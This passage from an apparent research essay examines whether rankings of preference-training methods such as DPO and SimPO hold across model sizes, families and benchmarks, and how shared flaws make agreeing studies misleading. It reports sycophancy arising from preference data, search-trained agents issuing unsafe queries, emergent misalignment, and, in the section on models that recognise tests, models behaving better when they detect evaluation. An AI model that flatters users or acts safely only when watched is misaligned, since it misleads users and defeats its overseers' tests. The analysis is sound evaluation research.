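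The values of SimPO's hyperparameters are a further suspect. Li used $\beta=0.1$, a common choice for DPO, whereas Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, searched values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, guided by the original paper. To see why this matters, let $m$ be the amount by which the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's. The strength with which SimPO's loss pushes the two apart is

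$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta m).$$

Pan and colleagues found that $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.2$ worked best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At 7 billion parameters, Li used the same model and learning rate.

| Gap $m$ | Push with $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | Push with $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

With the tuned values, training pushes hard at first and eases off once the answers are well apart. With Li's values, the push starts about thirty times weaker and hardly eases off. This might hurt a small model more than a large one, in which case tuning SimPO at each size could remove the reversal. SimPO does seem able to get good results with small models. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.0 to 33.8 per cent, although both the task and the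 model family were different.

The number of training steps may have changed too. SFT took 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters and about 330 at 7 billion, a 27-fold increase for a little over twice as many parameters, though the stated number of epochs was the same. The increase could be due to extra training steps or slower use of memory.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training 3- and 7-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps, with and without LoRA, tuning SimPO at each size and applying both scoring rules. Until someone runs it, SimPO's rise could be due to any of LoRA's effect at 7 billion parameters, the choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, longer training and answer format.

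The evidence for the reversal between SFT and DPO is stronger. DPO trailed SFT by about 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it led by 7.4 points under strict matching and 4.7 under flexible matching. However, SFT trained on different answers than DPO did, so the data could explain the reversal. SFT used GSM8K's solutions, and a model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to gain from them.

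### From school arithmetic to other tasks

Li also tested five of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. The methods had been 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but were only 0.54 points apart on MATH.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 |

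The five methods are effectively tied on MATH, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst scores. SimPO's rise from last to second and SGRPO's drop from first to fourth are therefore not good evidence of a rank reversal.

The same thing happened on three benchmarks of science questions and common sense. The average scores of six trained models fell within a range of 0.47 points, and none was more than 0.29 points from the untrained model's 59.30. At 7 billion parameters, the range was 0.71 points.

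Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The results support this for models trained on GSM8K, whose scores on other tasks barely changed. They don't show how the methods would compare if the models were trained on competition problems or science questions. If training doesn't change a model's performance on a task, scores on that task can't show which training method is better.

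In a separate experiment, Li compared 20 variants of DPO, including the original, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds each. The original averaged 49.8 on GSM8K, while ORPO had the highest average, 53.9, and SimPO the lowest, 38.2. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, we should expect about one false alarm, so Li divided the threshold by 19 (a Bonferroni correction). Under this stricter threshold, SimPO was significantly worse than DPO and no variant was significantly better.

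The variants may still differ in quality. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and another method that varied as much would need an average lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test with five seeds. ORPO's scores varied less, but its 4.1-point lead still didn't pass. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very large improvements on this task, but weak evidence against improvements of 2 or 3 points. The doubts about SimPO's $\beta$ apply here too.

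### From one model family to another

Li used only Qwen models, so the study can't show whether the rankings hold in other model families. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families with six methods. They used LoRA and versions of the same preference data throughout. GPT-5.4 mini graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a conversation test with 80 turns.

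| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Each model family has a different winner, and SimPO ranks last on SmolLM and first on Llama. But if individual marks have a standard deviation of 2.5, an average over 80 marks has a standard error of about 0.28, so most of these gaps could be noise. On Qwen, all the methods except ORPO are within 0.11 of each other.

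ORPO's collapse on Llama is much too large for that explanation. But in the study by Gorbatovski's team, which also used a Llama model, ORPO matched DPO after tuning, and in Li's comparison it had the highest average of 20 variants. The collapse is at least as likely to come from a poor learning rate or another fault in this setup as from a general weakness of ORPO on Llama models.

Pan and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO more thoroughly and found a difference that repeats across model families. They used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each both as a base model that they first trained with SFT and as the developer's instruction-trained model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on ArenaHard.

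| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | ArenaHard: DPO | ArenaHard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 10.5 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen base | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

SimPO led on both benchmarks when training started from either base model, and DPO led on both when it started from either instruct model, though by only half a point for Qwen. Since the order changed in both model families, the change is probably not due to a quirk of one family. The training data are a more likely explanation, because the base models were trained on an existing preference dataset, while each instruct model was trained on its own answers, ranked by a reward model.

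In the existing set, the shorter answer in a pair was on average 46.5 per cent shorter than the longer one, compared with 29.6 per cent in the Llama instruct model's own answers and 22.4 per cent in Qwen's. SimPO corrects for length by averaging over tokens, and Pan and colleagues suggest that this helps less when the answers are closer in length. They changed the starting model and the data together, so we can't tell from the experiment which was responsible. Training the base models on their own answers would help separate the two effects.

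### Sycophancy and other measures of safety

A win on a conversation benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be honest with its users. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is one of the few safety-related behaviours that researchers have measured across several models and stages of training. Many have blamed preference training for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing three open models after each stage. The table shows the change in sycophancy, in percentage points, from the end of SFT to the end of preference training.

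| Measure of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user on matters of opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Protects the user's self-image in personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases. For Tülu 3, whether sycophancy increased depends on the measure. The models differ in size, training data and method (SmolLM3 used APO, which is related to DPO), so these results don't show why OLMo became more sycophantic on every measure.

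Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model at first answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Tülu 3 did so slightly less often after DPO than after SFT. The two studies used different questions and objections but found the same direction of change in each model, although the size of the change in OLMo differed widely between them.

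The source of the preference data seems to explain the difference between the models. In nearly half of OLMo's preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues found no examples of a model giving in to users in the preference data, but training on these pairs still produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35 per cent. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent, well below its level after SFT. When they trained Tülu 3 on new pairs written by the same two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled.

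They also trained 15 versions of OLMo on answer pairs from different writers. Let $s_C$ be the rate at which the writer of the chosen answers gives in, and $s_R$ the rate for the writer of the rejected answers. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. It is zero when the two writers are equally sycophantic and negative when the writer of the rejected answers is more sycophantic.

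The choice among preference losses mattered much less. Six other objectives, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, made OLMo at least as sycophantic as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. With OLMo's data, preference training is therefore worse than SFT for sycophancy across all seven losses. But DPO can reduce sycophancy when the writers' roles are reversed, which a team that varied only the loss would have missed.

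A test can also mislead if its scorer looks only for agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that such a scorer may confuse being polite with accepting a false premise. It recommends scoring agreement and correctness separately.

One safety ranking has held in two model families. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models to answer questions with a search engine. They then gave the models harmful requests, with a short added instruction that made them search before they could refuse. Both training methods made the models' search queries less safe, and GRPO did so more than PPO across families and sizes. A single judging model scored the queries, but its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample of 100 requests.

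It matters that this team included Llama because, of the tool-use training systems they surveyed, 92 per cent used Qwen 2.5 and 38 per cent used Llama 3. A ranking found only on Qwen models may well hold on others, but this is uncertain until someone tests it.

### Ten alignment failures and larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied transfer across a much wider range of safety measures. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an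 hour and saw its score before trying again. The agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on one of them and the trained model scores $s$, with 1 as a perfect score, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved is

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that work on several measures at once. A method that achieved 40, 40 and 10 per cent would score 25 per cent, below the ordinary average of 30. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

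Chen and colleagues tested transfer in three ways:

- They kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw. It tested the same underlying failure in new scenarios, subjects or formats. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- They applied one leading method per failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement remained.
- They used Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

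These results are good evidence that improvements can carry over to new tests and moderately larger models. They are much weaker evidence that rankings carry over, because each comparison was with an untrained model. Suppose method A achieves 40 per cent of the possible improvement on a small model and method B achieves 30, while on a larger model A achieves 20 and B achieves 35. Both methods improve the larger model too, but B now ranks above A.

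In a smaller experiment in the same study, the ranking changed with the measure. The team repeated the search for two failures, accepting only methods that a judging model rated as novel. For sycophancy, the novel method beat the ordinary one on the agents' benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was only slightly better than no training. For power seeking, the two methods were about equal on the benchmarks, but the novel one was much safer in the audit. A team choosing by benchmark score alone would have picked the method that did worse in the audit for sycophancy, and would have had almost no basis for choosing one for power seeking.

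The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers. On each of the seven failures the humans worked on, the agents' best method produced a larger improvement than the best human idea. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

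As their safety scores improved, the models may also have become worse at following precise instructions. Their scores for this fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. These drops passed the study's check on general ability because the test was too small to distinguish them clearly from chance.

Some effects may not appear until models are much larger than 7 billion or even 33 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Among ten open models, each trained with two seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed a significant effect both times. The two models with 8 billion or fewer showed no significant effect with either seed, but neither did one with 120 billion,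 so size isn't the whole explanation. Researchers who compared secure and insecure training data only on small models could easily have concluded that the choice made no difference.

Chen and colleagues did try the search on one much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This shows that the search can work on such a model, but it is weaker evidence of transfer because the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that provided the final score.

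### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as in use. But a capable model may behave more carefully if it notices that a scenario looks artificial or that its answer is likely to be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

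A model's ability to recognise tests can reverse the ranking of two training methods if recognition is more common after one than after the other. Suppose a model fails at rate $f$ in ordinary use, recognises a share $q$ of tests, and never fails a test it recognises. Its measured failure rate is then $f(1-q)$.

| Method | Failure rate in use | Share of tests recognised | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
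| A | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| B | 15% | 60% | 6% |

Method B looks safer although its model fails more often in use. More tests of the same kind would only make the 8 and 6 per cent figures more precise. If the model recognises several benchmarks as tests from the same cues, they agree because they share a flaw.

Test recognition also makes small models less reliable stand-ins for large ones, a problem that Harris's requirement of adequacy covers in general terms. A small model that seldom recognises tests may give a fairly accurate measure of two methods' effects. If a larger model recognises most of them, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing, and a change in the ranking may be due to that recognition rather than to the methods.

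Researchers can look for references to testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better test varies how realistic the scenario is while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same. In scenarios that closely resemble real use, B's advantage should remain if it comes from training, but shrink or reverse if it comes from recognising the test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which prevents a method from winning by teaching its model to spot tests.

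## When fragile results that agree support a general conclusion

Many comparisons of alignment methods are too narrow or noisy to settle much alone, because each covers only a model or two and a different setting might reverse the result. Several such results can still support a general claim if they agree, but the support is weaker if a single error could have produced them all.

### Five studies and one shared flaw

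Suppose the claim that method A is better than method B in general has a prior probability of 0.3. Each study favours A with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a win for A doubles the odds. If the studies' errors are independent, five wins multiply the odds by 32, from 3:7 to 96:7, and raise the probability of the claim to about 0.93.

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the studies share a flaw that makes every one of them favour A, whether or not A is better. The probability that all $n$ studies favour A is then

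$$0.2+0.8\times 0.8^n \ \text{ if the claim is true, and }\ 0.2+0.8\times 0.4^n \ \text{ if it is false.}$$

For five studies, these are 0.462 and 0.208. The odds of the claim now rise by a factor of only 2.2, which brings its probability to 0.49.

| Studies, all favouring A | Claim, if errors are independent | Claim, if all are open to the flaw | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
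| 3 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

A sixth win lowers the probability of the claim from 0.49 to 0.46 if the study is open to the same flaw. If the study is free of the flaw, the win doubles the odds as before and raises the probability to 0.66. If the flaw-free study favoured B instead, the probability would fall to 0.24.

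More agreement can weaken a claim, because noisy tests ought to disagree now and then. Even if A were better, five studies without the flaw would all favour A only 33 per cent of the time, whereas five studies with the flaw would always do so. An unbroken run of wins therefore makes the flaw more likely, and if the flaw is present, the studies are no evidence about whether A is better. From the fourth study on, the rising probability of the flaw outweighs the extra support for A.

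One loss can even strengthen the case for A. The claim has a probability of 0.70 after four wins and one loss, compared with 0.49 after five wins, because the loss rules out a flaw that makes every study favour A. If the flaw is milder and gives each study a 95 per cent chance of favouring A, the two probabilities are closer, at 0.61 and 0.52.

Unanimity is less suspicious when the tests are precise. If each study favoured A 99 times in 100 when A was better, five wins from studies that might share the original flaw would raise the claim's probability to 0.66, and a sixth would raise it slightly further. The weakening of the evidence also depends on the studies sharing the flaw. If each of the five original studies had a separate 0.2 chance of a flaw, their agreement would still raise the claim's probability to 0.82.

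### The variety of evidence

In philosophy, the *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the idea that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it has exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth.

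In one exception, a scientist uses the same doubtful instrument to test two predictions of a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has a 0.5 probability of being true, and the instrument has a 0.5 probability of being reliable. An unreliable instrument reports "yes" 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the prediction came true. Each prediction comes true with probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.545, but the second lowers it to 0.523. Both predictions were unlikely to come true, so two positive reports suggest that the instrument is unreliable and nearly always reports "yes".

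In another exception, two positive reports on a single prediction support it more strongly if they come from one instrument than from two. Suppose an instrument is reliable with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives a positive report at random 20 per cent of the time. Two positive reports from one such instrument multiply the odds that the prediction holds by 11.7, while one positive report from each of two such instruments multiplies them by 9.9. An instrument reporting at random would be unlikely to give two positive reports, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

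Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as if they gave random answers. A faulty source often errs in the same direction each time, and this is the better model for many alignment studies. If an AI judge picks winners at random, it will seldom favour method A in every study, so repeated wins for A make random judging unlikely. But if the judge prefers long answers and A produces them, it may favour A every time, and repetition can't reveal the bias.

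Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, worked out what follows when unreliable sources are biased. Suppose two reports concern different predictions but come from sources that are either both reliable, with probability $r$, or both biased. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a biased source favours the hypothesis, and let each prediction hold with probability $p$ if the hypothesis is true and $q$ if it is false. Two positive reports multiply the odds on the hypothesis by

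$$\frac{r\,p^2+(1-r)\,\alpha}{r\,q^2+(1-r)\,\alpha}.$$

The shared-flaw calculation uses this formula with $r=0.8$, $\alpha=1$, $p=0.8$ and $q=0.4$, and replaces the exponent 2 with the number of studies.

In their model, two agreeing sources always support a hypothesis more strongly if their reliability is independent than if they share it completely. But testing two different predictions doesn't always give more support than testing the same prediction twice. With $r=0.8$, $\alpha=1$, $p=0.3$ and $q=0.1$, two positive reports on the same prediction multiply the odds by 1.57, but positive reports on two different predictions multiply them by only 1.31. This is again because success on two unlikely predictions makes bias a more probable explanation.

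In Claveau's earlier model, the thesis had exceptions only when the sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier found that when the predictions can vary too, exceptions can occur even with sources that are probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Some of this is still in dispute. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, stress that what agreement shows depends on how one models unreliability. In alignment research, five benchmarks scored by one judge are like five predictions tested with one instrument, so adding a second judge with different biases usually helps more than adding a sixth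 benchmark.

### Shared flaws in alignment research

Several flaws could push many alignment studies towards the same result:

- *One family of base models.* If most teams train Qwen models, a quirk of Qwen can look like a general advantage of one method.
- *One preference dataset.* Many teams use UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers that an AI model has rated, or new answers to its prompts.
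- *One AI judge.* Many studies rely on AlpacaEval 2, so any bias in its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, affects all their scores.
- *Untuned baselines.* Teams that tune their own method and run the older one at default values will tend to favour the new method, even if they never share code or data.
- *Selective publication.* Researchers may publish wins and leave other results in a drawer.
- *One AI model running every replication.* Its habits and mistakes can recur in each.

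Selective publication can mislead readers even when every study is sound. Suppose researchers publish every study that favours A but only one in ten of the rest. With the probabilities used above, a published study will favour A 98 per cent of the time if A is better and 87 per cent of the time if it isn't. Five published studies that favour A then raise the probability of the claim from 0.3 to only 0.43. If researchers publish only results that favour A, the fact that a published study favours A is no evidence that A is better.

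Knowing how many studies people had started would help readers. If the five wins came from six independent studies and the sixth favoured B, the probability of the claim would be 82 per cent. If they came from twelve and the other seven favoured B, the probability would be below 1 per cent. The same problem arises within a paper when researchers test ten benchmarks and report the best three.

AI agents have made replication easy, but they have also created a new way for many replications to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose one AI model runs every replication of a comparison between DPO and a new safety method, and that it tends to make mistakes when it has to write a method from scratch. DPO is available in standard libraries, so the mistakes would mostly hurt the new method, and every replication might wrongly show that the new method has no advantage. Fifty such replications would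 be no better than one at ruling out the agent's mistakes as the cause.

A team can check for this by giving some replications to people or to another company's model, since two models may reach different conclusions, as they did in Gao and Xiao's reanalysis of published studies. The team can also include a comparison whose winner it already knows. If the agent doesn't find that winner, its other results deserve little trust.

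### An audit of the claim that no variant beats a well-tuned DPO

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO, most of them with a reported improvement. Sceptics reply that the variants do not beat DPO when its developers' rivals tune it properly. Four studies support the sceptics at least in part:

- Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse.
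- Li found no variant significantly better than DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.
- Spangher and colleagues placed both DPO and IPO in their top group, and no other variant.
- Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, found that DPO did better than KTO and ORPO at teaching a model to reason through mathematics problems. They made the rejected answers by changing digits in correct solutions or by asking a weaker model for the next step.

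Four papers report the contrary, each with a variant of its own:

- Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO.
- *AlphaDPO* (2024) adds to SimPO a margin that differs from pair to pair, depending on how far the model has moved from a reference model.
- Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, introduced RMiPO, which also adjusts the margin for each pair but needs no reference model.
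- Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, rescaled the gap between the two answers so that a single value replaces SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

| Study | Better than DPO? | Base models | Preference data | Main scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | No clear winner | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Mostly UltraFeedback | Mostly GPT judges |
| Li | None significantly, at 1.5B | Qwen | Model's own answers to GSM8K | Checked answers |
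| Spangher and colleagues | None clearly | Gemma | Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF | Reward models, a rule, Gemma judge |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Not KTO or ORPO | Mainly Falcon2 | GSM8K solutions and altered copies | Checked answers |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 judges |
| *AlphaDPO* | SimPO, AlphaDPO | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | Same as Meng's | GPT-4 judges |
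| Liao and colleagues | RMiPO and others | Llama, Mistral | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 judges |
| Fan and colleagues | ξ-DPO and others | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | Same as Meng's | GPT-4 judges |

The four contrary papers use much the same base models, prompts and judges, partly because Meng's team encouraged others to adopt its settings to make comparisons fairer. Shared settings make the papers easier to compare, but they also mean that a bias in the data or the judge could affect all four.

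The papers also share scores. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline extensively, yet their scores for the starting models, DPO and five other methods are identical to those of Meng and colleagues in all 84 places where both report a number. Fresh training runs would almost never match this closely. Every baseline score that Fan and colleagues report on AlpacaEval 2 also matches the one in *AlphaDPO*. The four papers therefore seem to contain only two separate attempts to tune DPO.

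Those two attempts gave quite different results. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models that both teams trained.

| Model and training | Meng and colleagues | *AlphaDPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no further training | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| with DPO | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| with SimPO | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no further training | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| with DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 |
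| with SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 |

Both papers say they "thoroughly tune the hyperparameters for each baseline", and they used the same training data for Mistral. But DPO scored 6.5 points lower on Mistral in *AlphaDPO* than in the original paper, where SimPO beat DPO by only 5.3 points. The untrained models' scores differ by about 2 points between the papers, so differences in testing probably explain only part of this drop. In *AlphaDPO*, SimPO led DPO by 9.9 points on Mistral, even though SimPO also scored lower than in the original paper.

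DPO is easy to tune badly. When Liao's team trained a Mistral base model with several values of $\beta$, DPO did relatively well on the conversation test MT-Bench only at 0.01. It did much worse at the other values, and at some of them the model scored lower than it had before DPO training. A team that uses a common default such as 0.1 could therefore produce a weak baseline without meaning to.

The variants' advantage doesn't come entirely from the AI judge. Liao and colleagues also used six benchmarks that a program can score, including tests of mathematics and instruction following. On average, RMiPO scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on Llama and 2.0 points higher on Mistral. However, these leads don't show that DPO was tuned enough.

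Which method scores higher can also depend on whether the measure corrects for answer length. In *AlphaDPO*, SimPO beats DPO in all four settings with the correction, but without it DPO leads in three of the four, though by no more than 2 points. In the original SimPO experiments on Mistral Instruct, another variant, CPO, scored highest on ArenaHard, which had no length correction at the time. CPO's answers were about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's.

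### How strong the agreement is

The sceptical studies are more varied. They cover five model families and several kinds of data, and two of them check answers against known solutions, so no single judge or dataset can explain all four results. But they test different versions of the claim. Only Gorbatovski and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues compared DPO with many variants after a similar hyperparameter search for each method, and Spangher's team trained DPO online, which may help it.

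The study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which used the usual offline DPO, had more mixed results than its summary suggests. ORPO did best overall on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Mistral, SimPO scored highest on ArenaHard, and IPO had the highest length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2. These leads may be partly due to chance, but they don't support the claim that DPO is at least as good as every variant.

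Li used each variant's published default values, so the study can't show how any of them would perform after tuning. Lahlou and colleagues tested only two variants.

Three of the four studies also used insensitive tests, which produces a less obvious kind of agreement. They mostly report no clear difference, and an insensitive test tends to find none even when one exists. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, a Gemma model compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts and judged correctly about 70 per cent of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a method that truly won 80 per cent of comparisons would appear to win 62 per cent, and one that truly won 70 per cent would appear to win 58 per cent. The 10-point difference would shrink to 4 points, which is less than the uncertainty from using only 200 prompts.

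Some of the best support for the sceptics comes from Meng and colleagues, who wanted to show that DPO could be improved. They tested eight older methods besides SimPO and remark that many variants have no advantage over standard DPO. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, only one of the eight, R-DPO, beat DPO in any setting, and by at most 2.3 points. If the team tuned DPO too little, that may have helped SimPO, but it would also have made DPO easier for the older methods to beat. It is therefore hard to blame poor tuning of DPO for their mostly failing to beat it, unless the team tuned them even less.

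Li mentions a similar result for generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing images. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues found that most variants did no better than the original in controlled tests. That study shares no model, data or judge with the work on DPO. It can't show that SimPO fails to beat DPO, but it is a reason to start with a low probability, such as 0.3, that a newly published variant is better.

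### Why counting votes fails

Arguments from agreement give little guidance when studies disagree. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued that such disagreement is common in science and takes two forms. Results may contradict each other, or they may be so different in kind that it is unclear how to compare them. Both forms occur in comparisons of alignment methods. Meng's team found SimPO ahead of DPO on instruction-trained models, while Pan's team found DPO ahead. Nobody knows how many points on GSM8K are worth a 5-point lead with a GPT-4 judge.

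The four-to-four tie between papers on each side is misleading, because two of the contrary papers appear to reuse the DPO scores of the other two. Counting them separately treats one weak baseline as several pieces of evidence. The results from Meng and colleagues also support both sides, and so do Li's, because SimPO scored above DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Counting wins can give opposite answers within one experiment, depending on which differences are counted. Of the 19 variants that Li compared with DPO on the smaller model, 11 had a higher average score than DPO and 8 had a lower one, which looks like a narrow win for the variants. If only statistically significant differences count, the variants have no wins and one loss. The experiment's chance of detecting a 1-point difference was far below the 80 per cent that Li states, because the scores vary so much between seeds.

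More studies can make a vote less accurate. Suppose a variant has a true lead of 2 points and each study estimates it with a standard error of 1.8 points. Each study then has about a 20 per cent chance of finding a significant lead. The chance that most of five studies find one is 6 per cent, and with 25 studies it is below 0.1 per cent. Averaging the estimates works much better, because the average of five has a standard error of 0.8 points and about a 70 per cent chance of showing a significant lead.

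Averaging helps only with errors that differ between studies. If the variant gains an undeserved 3 points in every study because the researchers put too little effort into DPO, the average will contain the same 3 points, with a misleadingly small standard error. Averaging arithmetic accuracy with a judge's preferences also makes no sense. When such results conflict, looking for differences between the studies, such as the starting model or the source of the preference data, is more useful than averaging.

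The evidence therefore gives good support to the claim that most variants improve on DPO by a few points at most when both have had similar tuning, but not to the broader claim that no variant beats a well-tuned DPO. SimPO is the most serious possible exception, especially on length-corrected scores, though its advantage may depend on the starting model and the data. A comparison with new preference data, human judges and a fresh search over small values of $\beta$ for DPO would do much more to settle the question, whichever method won, than the existing comparisons. Another one that uses UltraFeedback, a GPT-4 judge and someone else's DPO scores would add little.

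## How much variation is enough

A team that wants to know whether SimPO beats DPO could train each method with more random seeds, try more base models and datasets, or rule out a specific alternative explanation. The best choice depends on the claim. More seeds can settle which method is better in one setting, but they add almost no support for a claim that it is better across settings.

### Seeds for a claim about one setting

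Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the same for both methods, and one method has a true lead of $d$ points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead (a *power* of 80 per cent), each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(z+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

seeds. Here $z$ is the number of standard errors that a lead must reach to count as statistically significant. It is 1.96 for a single comparison at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and 3.01 with Li's correction for 19 comparisons.

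The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.7 points, slightly less than Li found for KTO and SimPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model after fixing the seed fault.

| True lead | Seeds per method, one comparison | Seeds per method, 19 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6 | 10 |
| 2 points | 12 | 22 |
| 1 point | 46 | 86 |

A t-test needs one to three more runs, because the team must estimate the standard deviation from the same data. With the five seeds Li used for each variant, a true lead of 2 points would pass the stricter threshold only about one time in twenty.

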